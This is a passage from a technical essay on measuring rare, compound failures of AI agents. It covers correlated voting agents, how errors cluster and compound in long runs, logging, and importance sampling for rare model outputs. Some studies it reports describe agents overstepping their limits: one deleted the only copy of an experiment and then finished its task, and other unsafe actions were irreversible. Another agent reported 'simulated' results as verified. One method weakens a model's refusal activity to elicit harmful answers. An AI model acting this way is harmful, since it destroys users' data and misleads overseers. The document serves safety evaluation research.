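The example is a worst case that the team found with the linear program, so it doesn't show how wrong a copula would be in practice. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives some idea, with results for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A copula with one shared factor predicted 2.1%, and one fitted separately to every pair of models predicted 2.3%. The one-factor prediction was accurate for pairs, but the gap between the predicted and actual rates widened as Chen added more models.

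Chen's explanation is that some problems defeat every model. If such problems make up a share π of the total, the rate at which all models fail can't drop below π, however many models there are. In a Gaussian copula with imperfect correlation, that rate keeps falling towards zero as models are added. The evidence is only 17 problems, and if any of them had a wrong answer key, every model would also have been marked as failing it.

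Even so, an estimate that is too low by a factor of about 2.5 is far better than the independence product, which would be practically zero for 67 models. A fitted model can give a reasonable estimate, though not a bound, if it is fitted correctly. The copula needs the correlation between the hidden scores, which averaged 0.78 in Chen's data. Using the phi coefficient instead, which averaged 0.53, would have lowered the prediction from 2.1% to 0.16%.

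One standard choice for the invented company is the maximum-entropy model, which assumes as little as possible beyond the measured rates. It gives a loss rate of about 0.18%, or 1,800 losses a day. That is a sensible guess, but every rate from 0 to 0.4% fits the company's data equally well.

### Agents that vote on the same evidence

Companies sometimes ask several agents to vote before a risky action goes ahead. If the agents make the same mistakes, extra votes add less protection than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues calculate a similar figure for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

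effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For the ten judges, ρ was 0.21, which is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This number measures how precisely the judges' average error rate can be estimated, not the chance that most or all of them are wrong on the same question.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Shared errors may not be the only reason, since Chen found that weaker models can also outvote a stronger one.

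Using different models doesn't help if they all receive the same false information. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, describe a proposal to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service reports that nobody is using the copy, but the network records and the database's own status show active users. Three agents that see only the monitoring report may all approve the deletion, even if they run different models and reason correctly.

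He and Yu measure this weakness by counting how many separate faults it would take to reach enough voters to approve an action. If an action needs approval from three of five agents, and three of the agents read the same data feed, the count is one. Adding agents while still requiring only three approvals can't raise the count, because the original three can still approve the action. The count doesn't measure how likely the faults are. Two independent faults that each occur 10% of the time coincide 1% of the time, which is more often than a single fault that occurs 0.1% of the time.

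They simulated votes in which two of three agents had to approve, with one source of evidence corrupted:

| Agents and evidence | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% |

These numbers illustrate the argument but don't test it on real agents. The simulation contained no language models, and He and Yu chose how often bad evidence would mislead each voter. They have written 120 tasks for testing real models but have not reported any results. This comparison also left out faults that come from sharing a model, so using different models had little chance to help. Separate evidence made the simulated agents disagree in 91% of cases instead of 26%, which would warn an operator that one of the sources was wrong.

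The invented company could apply the same reasoning to the agent that approves deletions. Suppose the list of live servers is wrong in 1% of runs, and a wrong list misleads each agent 94% of the time, independently of the other. If both agents use the same list, it misleads both in 0.88% of runs. If each agent has its own list and the lists go wrong independently, both agents are misled in 0.0088% of runs, a hundredth as often. But if both lists come from the same database, an error in that database can still mislead both agents, and most of the improvement may disappear.

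## Long agent runs: mistakes that follow from earlier mistakes

A single agent's mistakes can depend on each other too. If an agent misjudges which server it is on at step 5, it may still be acting on that belief at step 50. We can study this dependence using success rates on tasks of different lengths, which are plentiful but hard to interpret, or step-by-step labels of individual runs, which are scarcer but more direct evidence.

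### Success and task length

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was about a fifth as long.

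Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of these data. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. If it is constant, like the chance that a radioactive atom decays in the next minute, the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The formula also fixes every other horizon. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The formula gives 19 minutes for the latter, which is within the noise.

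Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, k:

S(t) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k).

The hazard is now proportional to t^(k − 1). It is constant if k is 1, rises if k is greater than 1 and falls if k is less than 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Better models had a lower hazard at every task length, but their k was no different from that of weaker models. The value of k makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon:

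| k | Success on tasks a quarter as long as T₅₀ | Success on tasks four times as long as T₅₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 74% | 20% |
| 0.37 | 66% | 31% |

Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not convince him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better.

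The data don't show which falling-hazard curve is right. METR's choice, a log-logistic curve, fits about as well as the Weibull, and Hamilton found that each fit better for seven models. But the two curves give very different predictions at high reliability. Ord calculated that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the rate of a rare failure by extending either curve.

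### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

METR's data don't record when in a run an agent fails. Each task has one length, and each attempt at it counts as a success or a failure, so the hazard curve compares short tasks with long ones. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task. The falling hazard therefore may not support Hamilton's later, reassuring interpretation that agents get past their problems and become safer as they go on.

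Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent succeeds on 84% of easy one-hour tasks and 6% of hard ones, or 45% overall. On two-hour tasks it succeeds on 71% and 0.4%, or 36% overall, whereas the same constant hazard for all tasks would predict 0.45², or 20%. The overall figures imply a 55% chance of failing in the first hour and, for runs that survive it, a 21% chance of failing in the second. The chance falls even though no task becomes safer, because almost all runs on hard tasks fail in the first hour and most of the runs that remain are on easy tasks.

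Tasks of the same length do seem to differ this much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each of these tasks had a 50% success rate, GPT-5 would pass all six runs on only 1 task in 64.

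The mixture may not explain all of the decline in hazard. But because of it, a k below 1 is compatible with mistakes that make further mistakes more likely, mistakes that make an agent more careful, or neither. Distinguishing these cases requires data on individual steps.

### Error rates after an error

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave language models puzzles such as rearranging a list of numbers through a series of swaps. The models had to write out the list after every swap, so each step could be checked. They got 3.1% of steps wrong after a correct step and 8.9% wrong after a wrong step, which is 2.87 times as often (95% confidence interval 2.58 to 3.19).

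If each step depends only on the one before it, these two rates imply that 3.3% of all steps are wrong. Any three consecutive steps would then all be wrong about 0.026% of the time, seven times as often as if mistakes were independent. But the models were reasoning in text without tools, so the ratio may not apply to agents.

In agents it appears to be larger. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs, both solved and failed, by agents that fixed software, operated a computer terminal or analysed biological data. They counted a step as wrong if it changed something, was a bad choice given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path to a solution. For the first two kinds of task they had labels for every step:

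| Task | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

These figures pool the steps of many runs, so a mixture of reliable and error-prone runs could produce the 11- to 14-fold ratio even if no error made the next one more likely. Suppose 95% of runs have a 1% chance of error at every step, 5% have a 60% chance, and no step influences any other. Pooling all the steps gives an error rate of 2.2% after a correct step and 46% after a wrong one, a ratio of about 21, because most wrong steps come from the error-prone runs.

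Rahman and colleagues found some evidence that mistakes lead to further mistakes. They had language models judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of mistakes judged new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. However, two judge models agreed only moderately well on this distinction.

Inserting mistakes into a model's history tests more directly whether earlier mistakes cause later ones. The experimenter takes runs that have been correct so far, copies each one, and replaces one of the model's earlier outputs in the copy with a wrong one. The model then continues both versions. Both sets contain the same tasks, so difficulty can't explain a difference in later errors. In the invented mixture, nearly all runs that have been correct for five steps are good ones, and no step influences another, so about 1% of later steps would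 be wrong in both sets. If the error rate were instead 1% after the correct history and 3% after the altered one, the inserted mistakes would have caused two thirds of the errors in the altered set.

With agents, the experimenter also has to change the agent's environment to match the inserted mistake. If the history records that the agent deleted a file but the file is still there, the agent may notice a contradiction that would not arise in real use. An inserted mistake may also be cruder than the ones the model makes itself. Anthropic used the same principle when it edited the record of the Mythos 5 run, although it inserted true evidence rather than mistakes.

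The reason an agent's mistakes cluster matters when choosing a remedy, because correcting the first mistake prevents the later ones only if it is causing them. An evaluator who only wants to know how often the mistakes occur together on a fixed mix of tasks doesn't need to know the reason.

### Mistakes that the agent repairs

If a failure needs several mistakes at once, a mistake that the agent corrects before the others happen usually can't contribute to it. So an evaluator needs to know how often and how quickly agents correct their mistakes.

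Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that used desktop applications and websites. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. An error counted as repaired if the agent removed it or its effects without outside help. Agents repaired 54.8% of errors in the desktop set and 32.8% in the web set. The median repair took two steps in the desktop set and three in the web set, but a few took dozens. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%.

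Of the 727 runs with at least one error, the agents completed the task in

- 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error,
- 18.0% of runs where they repaired some,
- 20.6% of runs where they repaired none.

The last two figures don't mean that partial repair is useless, because a run needs at least two errors to be in the middle group, whereas many runs in the last group may have had just one. The 60% also doesn't prove that repair caused the success, because an easy task makes both repair and success more likely.

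Feedback from the environment seems to greatly affect whether agents recover from a mistake. In the runs studied by Rahman and colleagues, software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained one, often because a failing test exposed a problem the agent had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task in only 19% of such runs, since their environment rarely showed whether a fix had worked.

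For the invented company, suppose the agent corrects 55% of its wrong guesses about which system it is in before they matter. The rate of A falls from 5% to 2.25%, and the independence product falls from 0.01% to 0.0045%. The true improvement could be smaller if the agent tends to overlook its wrong guess in the same runs in which it picks up a stray credential, because the corrections would then happen mostly in runs that were never going to lose data. Some mistakes also can't be undone. The PocketOS agent's delete command took effect at once, so noticing the mistake a step later would not have helped.

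Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across their runs, and 75% of them were irreversible. Some of the unsafe actions occurred in runs that passed, which a success rate would count in the agent's favour. In one such run, an agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then completed its task.

### Evidence from runs that failed

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) traced the origins of 95 failures in six multi-agent systems. Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of the study's two collections, that fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run.

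In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed. In 88% of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the locations as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses fully removed the fault. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem recurred.

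No human checked these labels directly, but most of the runs already had a human label for the decisive mistake. The step Claude labeled as the origin was within one step of that mistake in 59% of these runs, and more than one step earlier in many of the others. The two labels mark slightly different things, since a false belief can enter a plan well before an agent acts on it.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that decisive errors often came in the middle or late part of a run. The agents had to question a customer or explore a codebase before making any important choice, so there may have been little to get wrong early. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, three annotators found 381 local errors, or nearly eight per run. Each run had one critical error. Of the other errors, the agents later repaired 61.9%, 31.4% persisted to the end, and 6.6% stayed in place but did no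 harm.

Both sets of researchers chose these runs because they had failed, so the 72% and 88% describe failed runs and don't measure how often an agent ignores contrary evidence when it meets it. Suppose an agent goes wrong early in 1,000 runs, repairs the fault in 800 and fails in the other 200. Someone studying only the 200 failures would see that no response worked. They would also see contrary evidence going unused, because the runs in which the agent used it would mostly be among the 800.

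Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, examined 2,790 runs, including successful ones, of agents that search for information and write an answer. Harmful errors appeared in 67.7% of all runs and in 36.9% of the successful ones.

Looking only at failed runs can even reverse the apparent dependence between mistakes. Suppose two independent mistakes each occur in 10% of runs, and either one alone makes a run fail. Then 19% of runs fail. Each mistake appears in 53% of those failures, so if the mistakes were also independent among failures, both would appear in 28% of them. They appear together in only 5%. An evaluator who saw only the failed runs would conclude that each mistake makes the other less likely.

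### A run that goes wrong early

The effect of early trouble on the joint rate is easiest to see with round numbers. Suppose three mistakes each occur in 10% of runs. One run in ten has gone wrong early, and in those runs each mistake has a 50% chance of occurring. In the other runs each has a 5.56% chance, which keeps the overall rate at 10%. Within each group, the three mistakes are independent. Then

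joint rate = 0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.0556³ = 1.25% + 0.015% ≈ 1.27%.

Multiplying the mistake rates as if the mistakes were independent gives 0.1%, but the true rate is about thirteen times higher. The 10% of runs that went wrong early account for 99% of the joint failures. Eckhardt and Lee's calculation for programs has the same form, but it uses the difficulty of the input where this one uses the state of the run.

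More generally, suppose a share w of runs has r times the average rate of each of m mistakes. The joint rate is then larger than the independence product by a factor of

w × rᵐ + (1 − w) × ((1 − wr) / (1 − w))ᵐ.

Here w is 0.1 and r is 5. The factor is 2.8 for two mistakes, 12.7 for three and 63 for four. It doesn't depend on the marginal rates, so it also applies to the invented company. If one run in ten goes wrong early and makes mistakes A, B and C at five times their average rates, the loss rate is 0.127%, or about 1,270 losses a day, instead of 0.01%.

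Because of this dependence, an operator can reduce joint failures by targeting runs that go wrong early. In the round-number example, a monitor that stopped four out of five of these runs would stop 8% of all runs and cut the joint rate from 1.27% to 0.27%. Stopping 8% of runs at random would cut it only to about 1.17%.

### Does dependence make long tasks fail more often?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that success on long tasks falls faster than it would if errors were independent, because errors are positively correlated. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in four groups by length, for a total of 23,392 runs. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks have four times as many steps and errors are independent, it should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of them, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. With independent errors, another model,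 Mistral Nemo, should have dropped from 53.5% on short tasks to 28.6% on medium ones, but it dropped to 12.1%. Khanal and colleagues interpret these gaps as a sign that agents make one mistake and then persist in it.

But if one wrong step is enough to fail a task, this is an any-error failure, and clustering makes it rarer as long as the average error rate per step stays the same. The round-number example has this pattern:

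| Mistakes in the run | Independent | One run in ten goes wrong early |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| One | 24.3% | 17.1% |
| Two | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Three | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The same thing happens if each error directly causes the next. Suppose a run has 20 steps and an average error rate of 5% per step. If errors are independent, 36% of runs have no errors. If the error rate is 50% after a wrong step, the rate after a correct step has to fall to 2.6% to keep the average at 5%, and 57% of runs have no errors. Guo and colleagues likewise note that positive dependence in their own data would raise the chance of getting through without a mistake.

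Whether correlated errors raise the failure rate depends on how many errors it takes to make the run fail. Many agents can recover from an isolated mistake, so a task may fail only after several. In the 20-step example, clustering raises the share of runs with three or more errors from 7.5% to 14.6%, so an agent that can recover from two errors but not three would fail about twice as often. Khanal and colleagues' baseline assumes that one error is enough to cause failure.

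Other explanations fit their gaps at least as well. Steps may be harder in long tasks. Khanal and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones before completing the first subtask, as would happen if the steps were harder. The step counts are also rough. If long tasks had 5.4 times as many steps as short ones, rather than four times as many, Qwen3 30B's result would be exactly what we would expect if mistakes were independent.

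The two examples are also not typical. When the same fourth-power formula is applied to all ten models, eight do better on long tasks than it predicts, some slightly and some by a lot. For example, the formula predicts that DeepSeek V3's success rate will fall from 92.9% to 74%, but it fell only to 84.8%. On medium tasks, which have twice as many steps as short ones, four of the ten models do better than predicted. Success rates averaged over easy and hard tasks should be higher than the formula predicts, for the same reason that Hamilton's hazard falls.

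### What to log

To estimate how strongly mistakes depend on each other within a run, an evaluator needs a record of every run, including those that succeeded and those that somebody stopped. If storage is limited, the evaluator can keep all the failures and a random sample of the rest, as long as the log includes the sampling rate so that each kept success can count for several. For each run, the useful entries are:

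- The task, the versions of the model and the harness, and the number of the attempt, with at least two attempts at each task from the same starting state.
- Whether each component error occurred, at which step, and whether the agent had an opportunity to make it. An agent that never came across a stray credential hasn't passed a test of whether it would use one.
- When the agent noticed each error, if it did, and when its effects ended. Duan and colleagues record onset, recognition and recovery separately. From these an evaluator can tell whether two errors were in force at the same time or merely occurred in the same run.
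- Where each false belief came from and which later steps relied on it. Wang, Feng and colleagues keep a ledger of this kind, which lists when a claim enters a run, what supports it and where the agent reuses it.
- Why the run ended. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A run that stops early also gives later errors no chance to occur, so errors can seem less dependent than they are.

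Repeated attempts at the same task can separate the effect of the task from what happens within a run. The evaluator counts how often A and B occur in the same run, then how often A occurs in one attempt and B in another attempt at the same task. Two attempts share the task's difficulty but can't influence each other. Suppose the company finds A and B together in 1.0% of runs, and A in one attempt with B in the other in 0.7% of pairs of attempts, while the independence product is 0.5%. Differences between tasks then account for 0.2 percentage points of the excess, and dependence within runs for the other 0.3. Those 0.3 points also include the effect of anything that varies between attempts and affects both errors, such as a server that was slow that day.

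These are small differences between small rates. With 10,000 runs, the 1.0% rate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so we could distinguish the 0.3-point difference from zero but estimate its size only roughly.

Labeling can also introduce dependence between the recorded errors. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each failed run, and even the best model was right in fewer than a third of the runs. If one model labels all three errors and misunderstands a run, it may mislabel all three, and the log will show them occurring together when they did not. Where possible, the company should take its labels from system records. A few lines of code can check whether the agent used a certain credential or removed a backup, so a model or a person only has to judge whether the agent guessed wrong about the system.

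## Importance sampling on language models: making a rare output common and correcting for it

The invented company would need about a million ordinary runs to estimate a loss rate of 0.01% to within 10%. Importance sampling can get the same precision from far fewer runs. The evaluator alters the agent so that it loses data often, runs the altered version, and corrects for the alteration. The distribution the evaluator samples from, here the altered agent's, is called the proposal.

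### How the correction works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word (not an API token, as in the PocketOS case). At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. The probability of the whole output y is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. This probability is p(y) under the original model and q(y) under the altered one.

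The failure rate μ is the sum of p(y) over all failing outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) changes nothing:

μ = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)], with both sums over the failing outputs.

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the altered model, in which each failure counts as p(y)/q(y) and every other output counts as zero. So the evaluator draws N outputs from the altered model, keeps the failures, and calculates

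estimate = (1/N) × (sum of p(y)/q(y) over the failures).

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the weight of the output. A failure that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original has a weight of 0.001. Suppose the company's altered agent loses data in 200 of 1,000 runs, and those 200 runs have an average weight of 0.0005. The original agent's estimated failure rate is then 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or 0.01%.

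If the altered model can produce every failure the original can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. The evaluator also needs the token probabilities of both models. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can get them for a model with published weights.

### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal produces only failures and makes each one more likely by the same factor, 1/μ. Every weight is then μ, so a single sample gives μ exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, so the practical aim is an altered model that fails often, in the same ways and the same proportions as the original.

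Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the estimator's variance into two parts that match these aims. Let r be the share of the altered model's outputs that fail, and let D measure how unevenly it has amplified the different failures (D is a chi-squared divergence, and is zero if the factor is the same for all of them). Then

(relative standard error)² = [(1 − r) + D] / (r × N).

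If the company's altered agent fails in 20% of runs and D is zero, the company needs 400 runs instead of a million to get a relative standard error of 10%. If D is 9, it needs 4,900 runs.

The usual check on the weights is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

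The effective sample size of 100 failures with equal weights is 100. If one failure weighs 100 times as much as each of the others, the effective sample size is only about 4, because that failure supplies half of the estimate. In a very large sample, the effective sample size is the number of failures divided by 1 + D, so a D of 9 reduces it to 10% of the number of failures.

### A missing route to failure

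When a failure needs several errors at once, making only one of them common is not enough. If the altered agent always removes the backup but makes errors A and B at their usual rates, it loses data in 0.5% of runs, and estimating the rate with 10% precision still takes about 20,000 runs. If it makes each of the three errors independently in half of its runs, it loses data in 12.5% of them, and 700 runs are enough, provided the importance weights are even.

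But amplifying the errors one by one can hide a common cause. Suppose that, as in the beta-factor example, the company's agent loses data in 0.2% of runs because it trusts a stale label, and in another 0.0085% because the three errors coincide by chance. The evaluator builds an altered agent that makes each error often but rarely looks at labels. This agent loses data through chance coincidence in 20% of its runs and through the label in only 0.001%.

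In 99% of experiments with 1,000 runs, the label causes no losses. The evaluator sees about 200 losses with equal weights, which give an effective sample size of about 200 and an estimate of 0.0085%, with a standard error of about 6% of the estimate. The evaluator sees no sign of a problem, but the estimate is about 25 times too low. In the other 1% of experiments, the label causes one loss. Its weight is 0.2% / 0.001%, or 200, which raises the estimate to about 20%, nearly 100 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over all experiments, but an evaluator runs only one.

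Yang and colleagues point out that the effective sample size cannot reveal such a gap, since it depends only on weights the evaluator has observed. Another common check is whether the weights of all outputs, failures and successes together, average 1. Missing the label would lower that average by 0.002, which is too little to notice.

Drawing a tenth of the runs from the original agent, and calculating every weight against the mixture, caps the weights at 10. In the example, this still leaves an 81% chance of seeing no loss through the label. In the other 19% of cases, the estimate would be about five times too high instead of 100 times.

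### Harmful answers from steered models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful answers. They put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters, and used another model to judge the answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it answered each question 10,000 times, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

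The proposal was a version of the model in which a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing had been weakened. To keep the importance weights even, it also blended in some of the original model's token probabilities or switched back to the original model partway through an answer. The settings were chosen using a tenth of the questions. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

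The reference values are unreliable at that rate because they came from only 10,000 direct samples per question. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, 37% of questions will have no harmful answers in their samples, and the main comparison leaves those questions out. The remaining references average about 1.6 in 10,000, so even a perfect estimate would look too low. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, any question that stays in the comparison has a reference at least ten times too high. The comparison is much more informative for rates near 1 in 1,000.

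Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each question 25 times. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the most harmful rewording. Estimating the rate in real use therefore also requires sampling over situations and prompts.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

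Yang and colleagues chose artificial events so that they could check much smaller probabilities. In most of these events, a particular token appears somewhere in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Ordinary outputs then give a precise reference value even if the token never appears in them. Adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to the token at each step, until the token first appears, gives an unbiased estimate of the rate. About a million outputs were enough to estimate a rate of 1 in a billion with a standard error of 1.3%. Counting appearances would take about 100 billion outputs to reach a standard error of 10%.

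For each event, they trained a copy of the model to give the target token a higher probability, with a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty grew if the effective sample size fell too low. They tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion).

On GPT-2, importance sampling with 128 samples per estimate put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the reference rate, averaged across events with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million. For 50-token outputs and rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Each altered model also took 38,400 outputs to train, but even with that included, importance sampling used about 950 times less compute.

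A factor of ten is a loose standard for accuracy. Direct sampling meets it once the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one case, which takes about 3/μ outputs by the rule of three. The advantage of importance sampling shrank under stricter accuracy requirements.

The events closest to conjunctive failures required three particular tokens to appear in a 10-token output, in any order. The last column includes the cost of training:

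| Required tokens | Rate | Direct samples needed | Importance samples needed | Reduction in samples | Reduction in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 0.66% | 455 | 256 | 1.8 times | 0.007 times |
| the, was, people | 0.051% | 5,927 | 384 | 15 times | 0.09 times |
| a, the, king | 0.020% | 15,118 | 384 | 39 times | 0.23 times |
| the, was, village | 0.0081% | 37,162 | 640 | 58 times | 0.56 times |
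| the, was, connect | 0.00037% | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196 times | 11 times |

A number below 1 in the last column means direct sampling took less compute. This was true of four of the five events, including the one whose rate is closest to the company's 0.01%. An altered model has to be trained only once, however many samples are drawn from it, so importance sampling would compare better if an evaluator wanted more accuracy.

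Events that required the tokens in a fixed order were easier. For "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, importance sampling reduced the number of samples by a factor of 2,090 and the total compute by a factor of 35. When the three tokens can appear in any order, a proposal has to raise the probability of all six orders by similar factors. An agent's mistakes can also come in different orders. The company loses its data whether the backup disappears before or after the agent picks up the stray credential.

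These events are still much simpler than an agent's mistakes. The team could train the altered model directly on the probability of each required token, but no single token corresponds to acting on an unchecked guess. For such mistakes, Yang and colleagues suggest making a necessary condition more common, such as issuing a delete command. In a preliminary test, they used a model trained to produce only "connect" to estimate the probability of events that also required other tokens. The error grew with each added requirement, as we would expect if the training left those other tokens about as rare as before.

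Evaluators can also search for rare outputs without training a proposal. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from physics that repeatedly cuts an output at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and favours rewrites that score higher on some measure. Yang and colleagues tried this method on five of their events, using somewhat more computing power than their own method needs for one estimate. It gave good estimates for the two events with rates above 1 in 100,000. For the other three, with rates below 2 in a million, it found no cases and so estimated zero, even though they had applied a standard check for convergence. Their own method was within a factor of about 1.5 on all five.

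### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Reichherzer and colleagues use a pair of models, one from before and one from after the training that made a failure rare. Blending the two gives a whole path of models. If s is the position on the path, the probability of each possible next token u follows

log p_s(u) = (1 − s) × log p_before(u) + s × log p_after(u) − constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The earlier model is at s = 0 and the later one is at s = 1. A negative s reverses the training and goes beyond the earlier model, until the failure is common.

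An evaluator can use samples from such a point as a proposal for importance sampling, or can extrapolate from the failure rates at several points. The logarithm of the failure rate tends to follow a straight line along much of the path. Suppose the rate is 10% at s = −2, 1% at s = −1 and 0.1% at s = 0. Continuing the line gives an estimate of 0.01% at s = 1, the model of interest, without observing any failures from that model.

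Logit-path extrapolation, the earlier form of this idea, measures the failure rate at several points and fits a line. The method from Reichherzer and colleagues needs only one point. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm is the average slope of those outputs' log-probabilities. The evaluator can calculate the slope of each sampled failure's log-probability from the two models' token probabilities. With the same number of judged outputs, the typical error was a factor of 1.35 for the one-point method and 2.11 for a line through four points.

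They tested the method on Qwen3-8B, after training versions of it to write more secure code. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret strings without the running time revealing anything about them, and it fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. Each estimate used 1,024 judged outputs. Of 41 extrapolated estimates, for rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. Some of the direct counts contained only five failures, so those counts are uncertain by a factor of two or three.

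Importance sampling on the same outputs did equally well on short expressions, where failures take a single form. On whole functions, where they take several, it sometimes went badly wrong. Each row of this table is one task at one stage of training. "Coverage" is the share of failures in the direct count whose exact program also appeared among the sampled failures, and a perfect estimate would have a ratio of 1:

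| Task | Direct count | Coverage | Extrapolation ÷ count | Importance sampling ÷ count (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later model | 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.02) |
| File conversion, later model | 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 (0.021 to 0.091) |
| File conversion, intermediate model | 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 (0.19 to 52) |
| Encryption, earlier model | 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 (0.85 to 2.11) |

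In the first row, importance sampling gives a rate 77 times too low, and even the top of its confidence interval is 50 times too low. In the third row, one rare failure turned up by chance and made the estimate 11 times too high. The company's example with the stale label has both kinds of error. An evaluator would not know the coverage, because measuring it requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

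The file conversion task shows how importance sampling can miss a route to failure. Training had taught the model to load files with a safe function, so reversing the training brings back the unsafe one. But in all the failures that remained in the two trained models, the code used the safe function and didn't handle an error it can raise. Making the old failure common again therefore does little to measure how often the new one happens.

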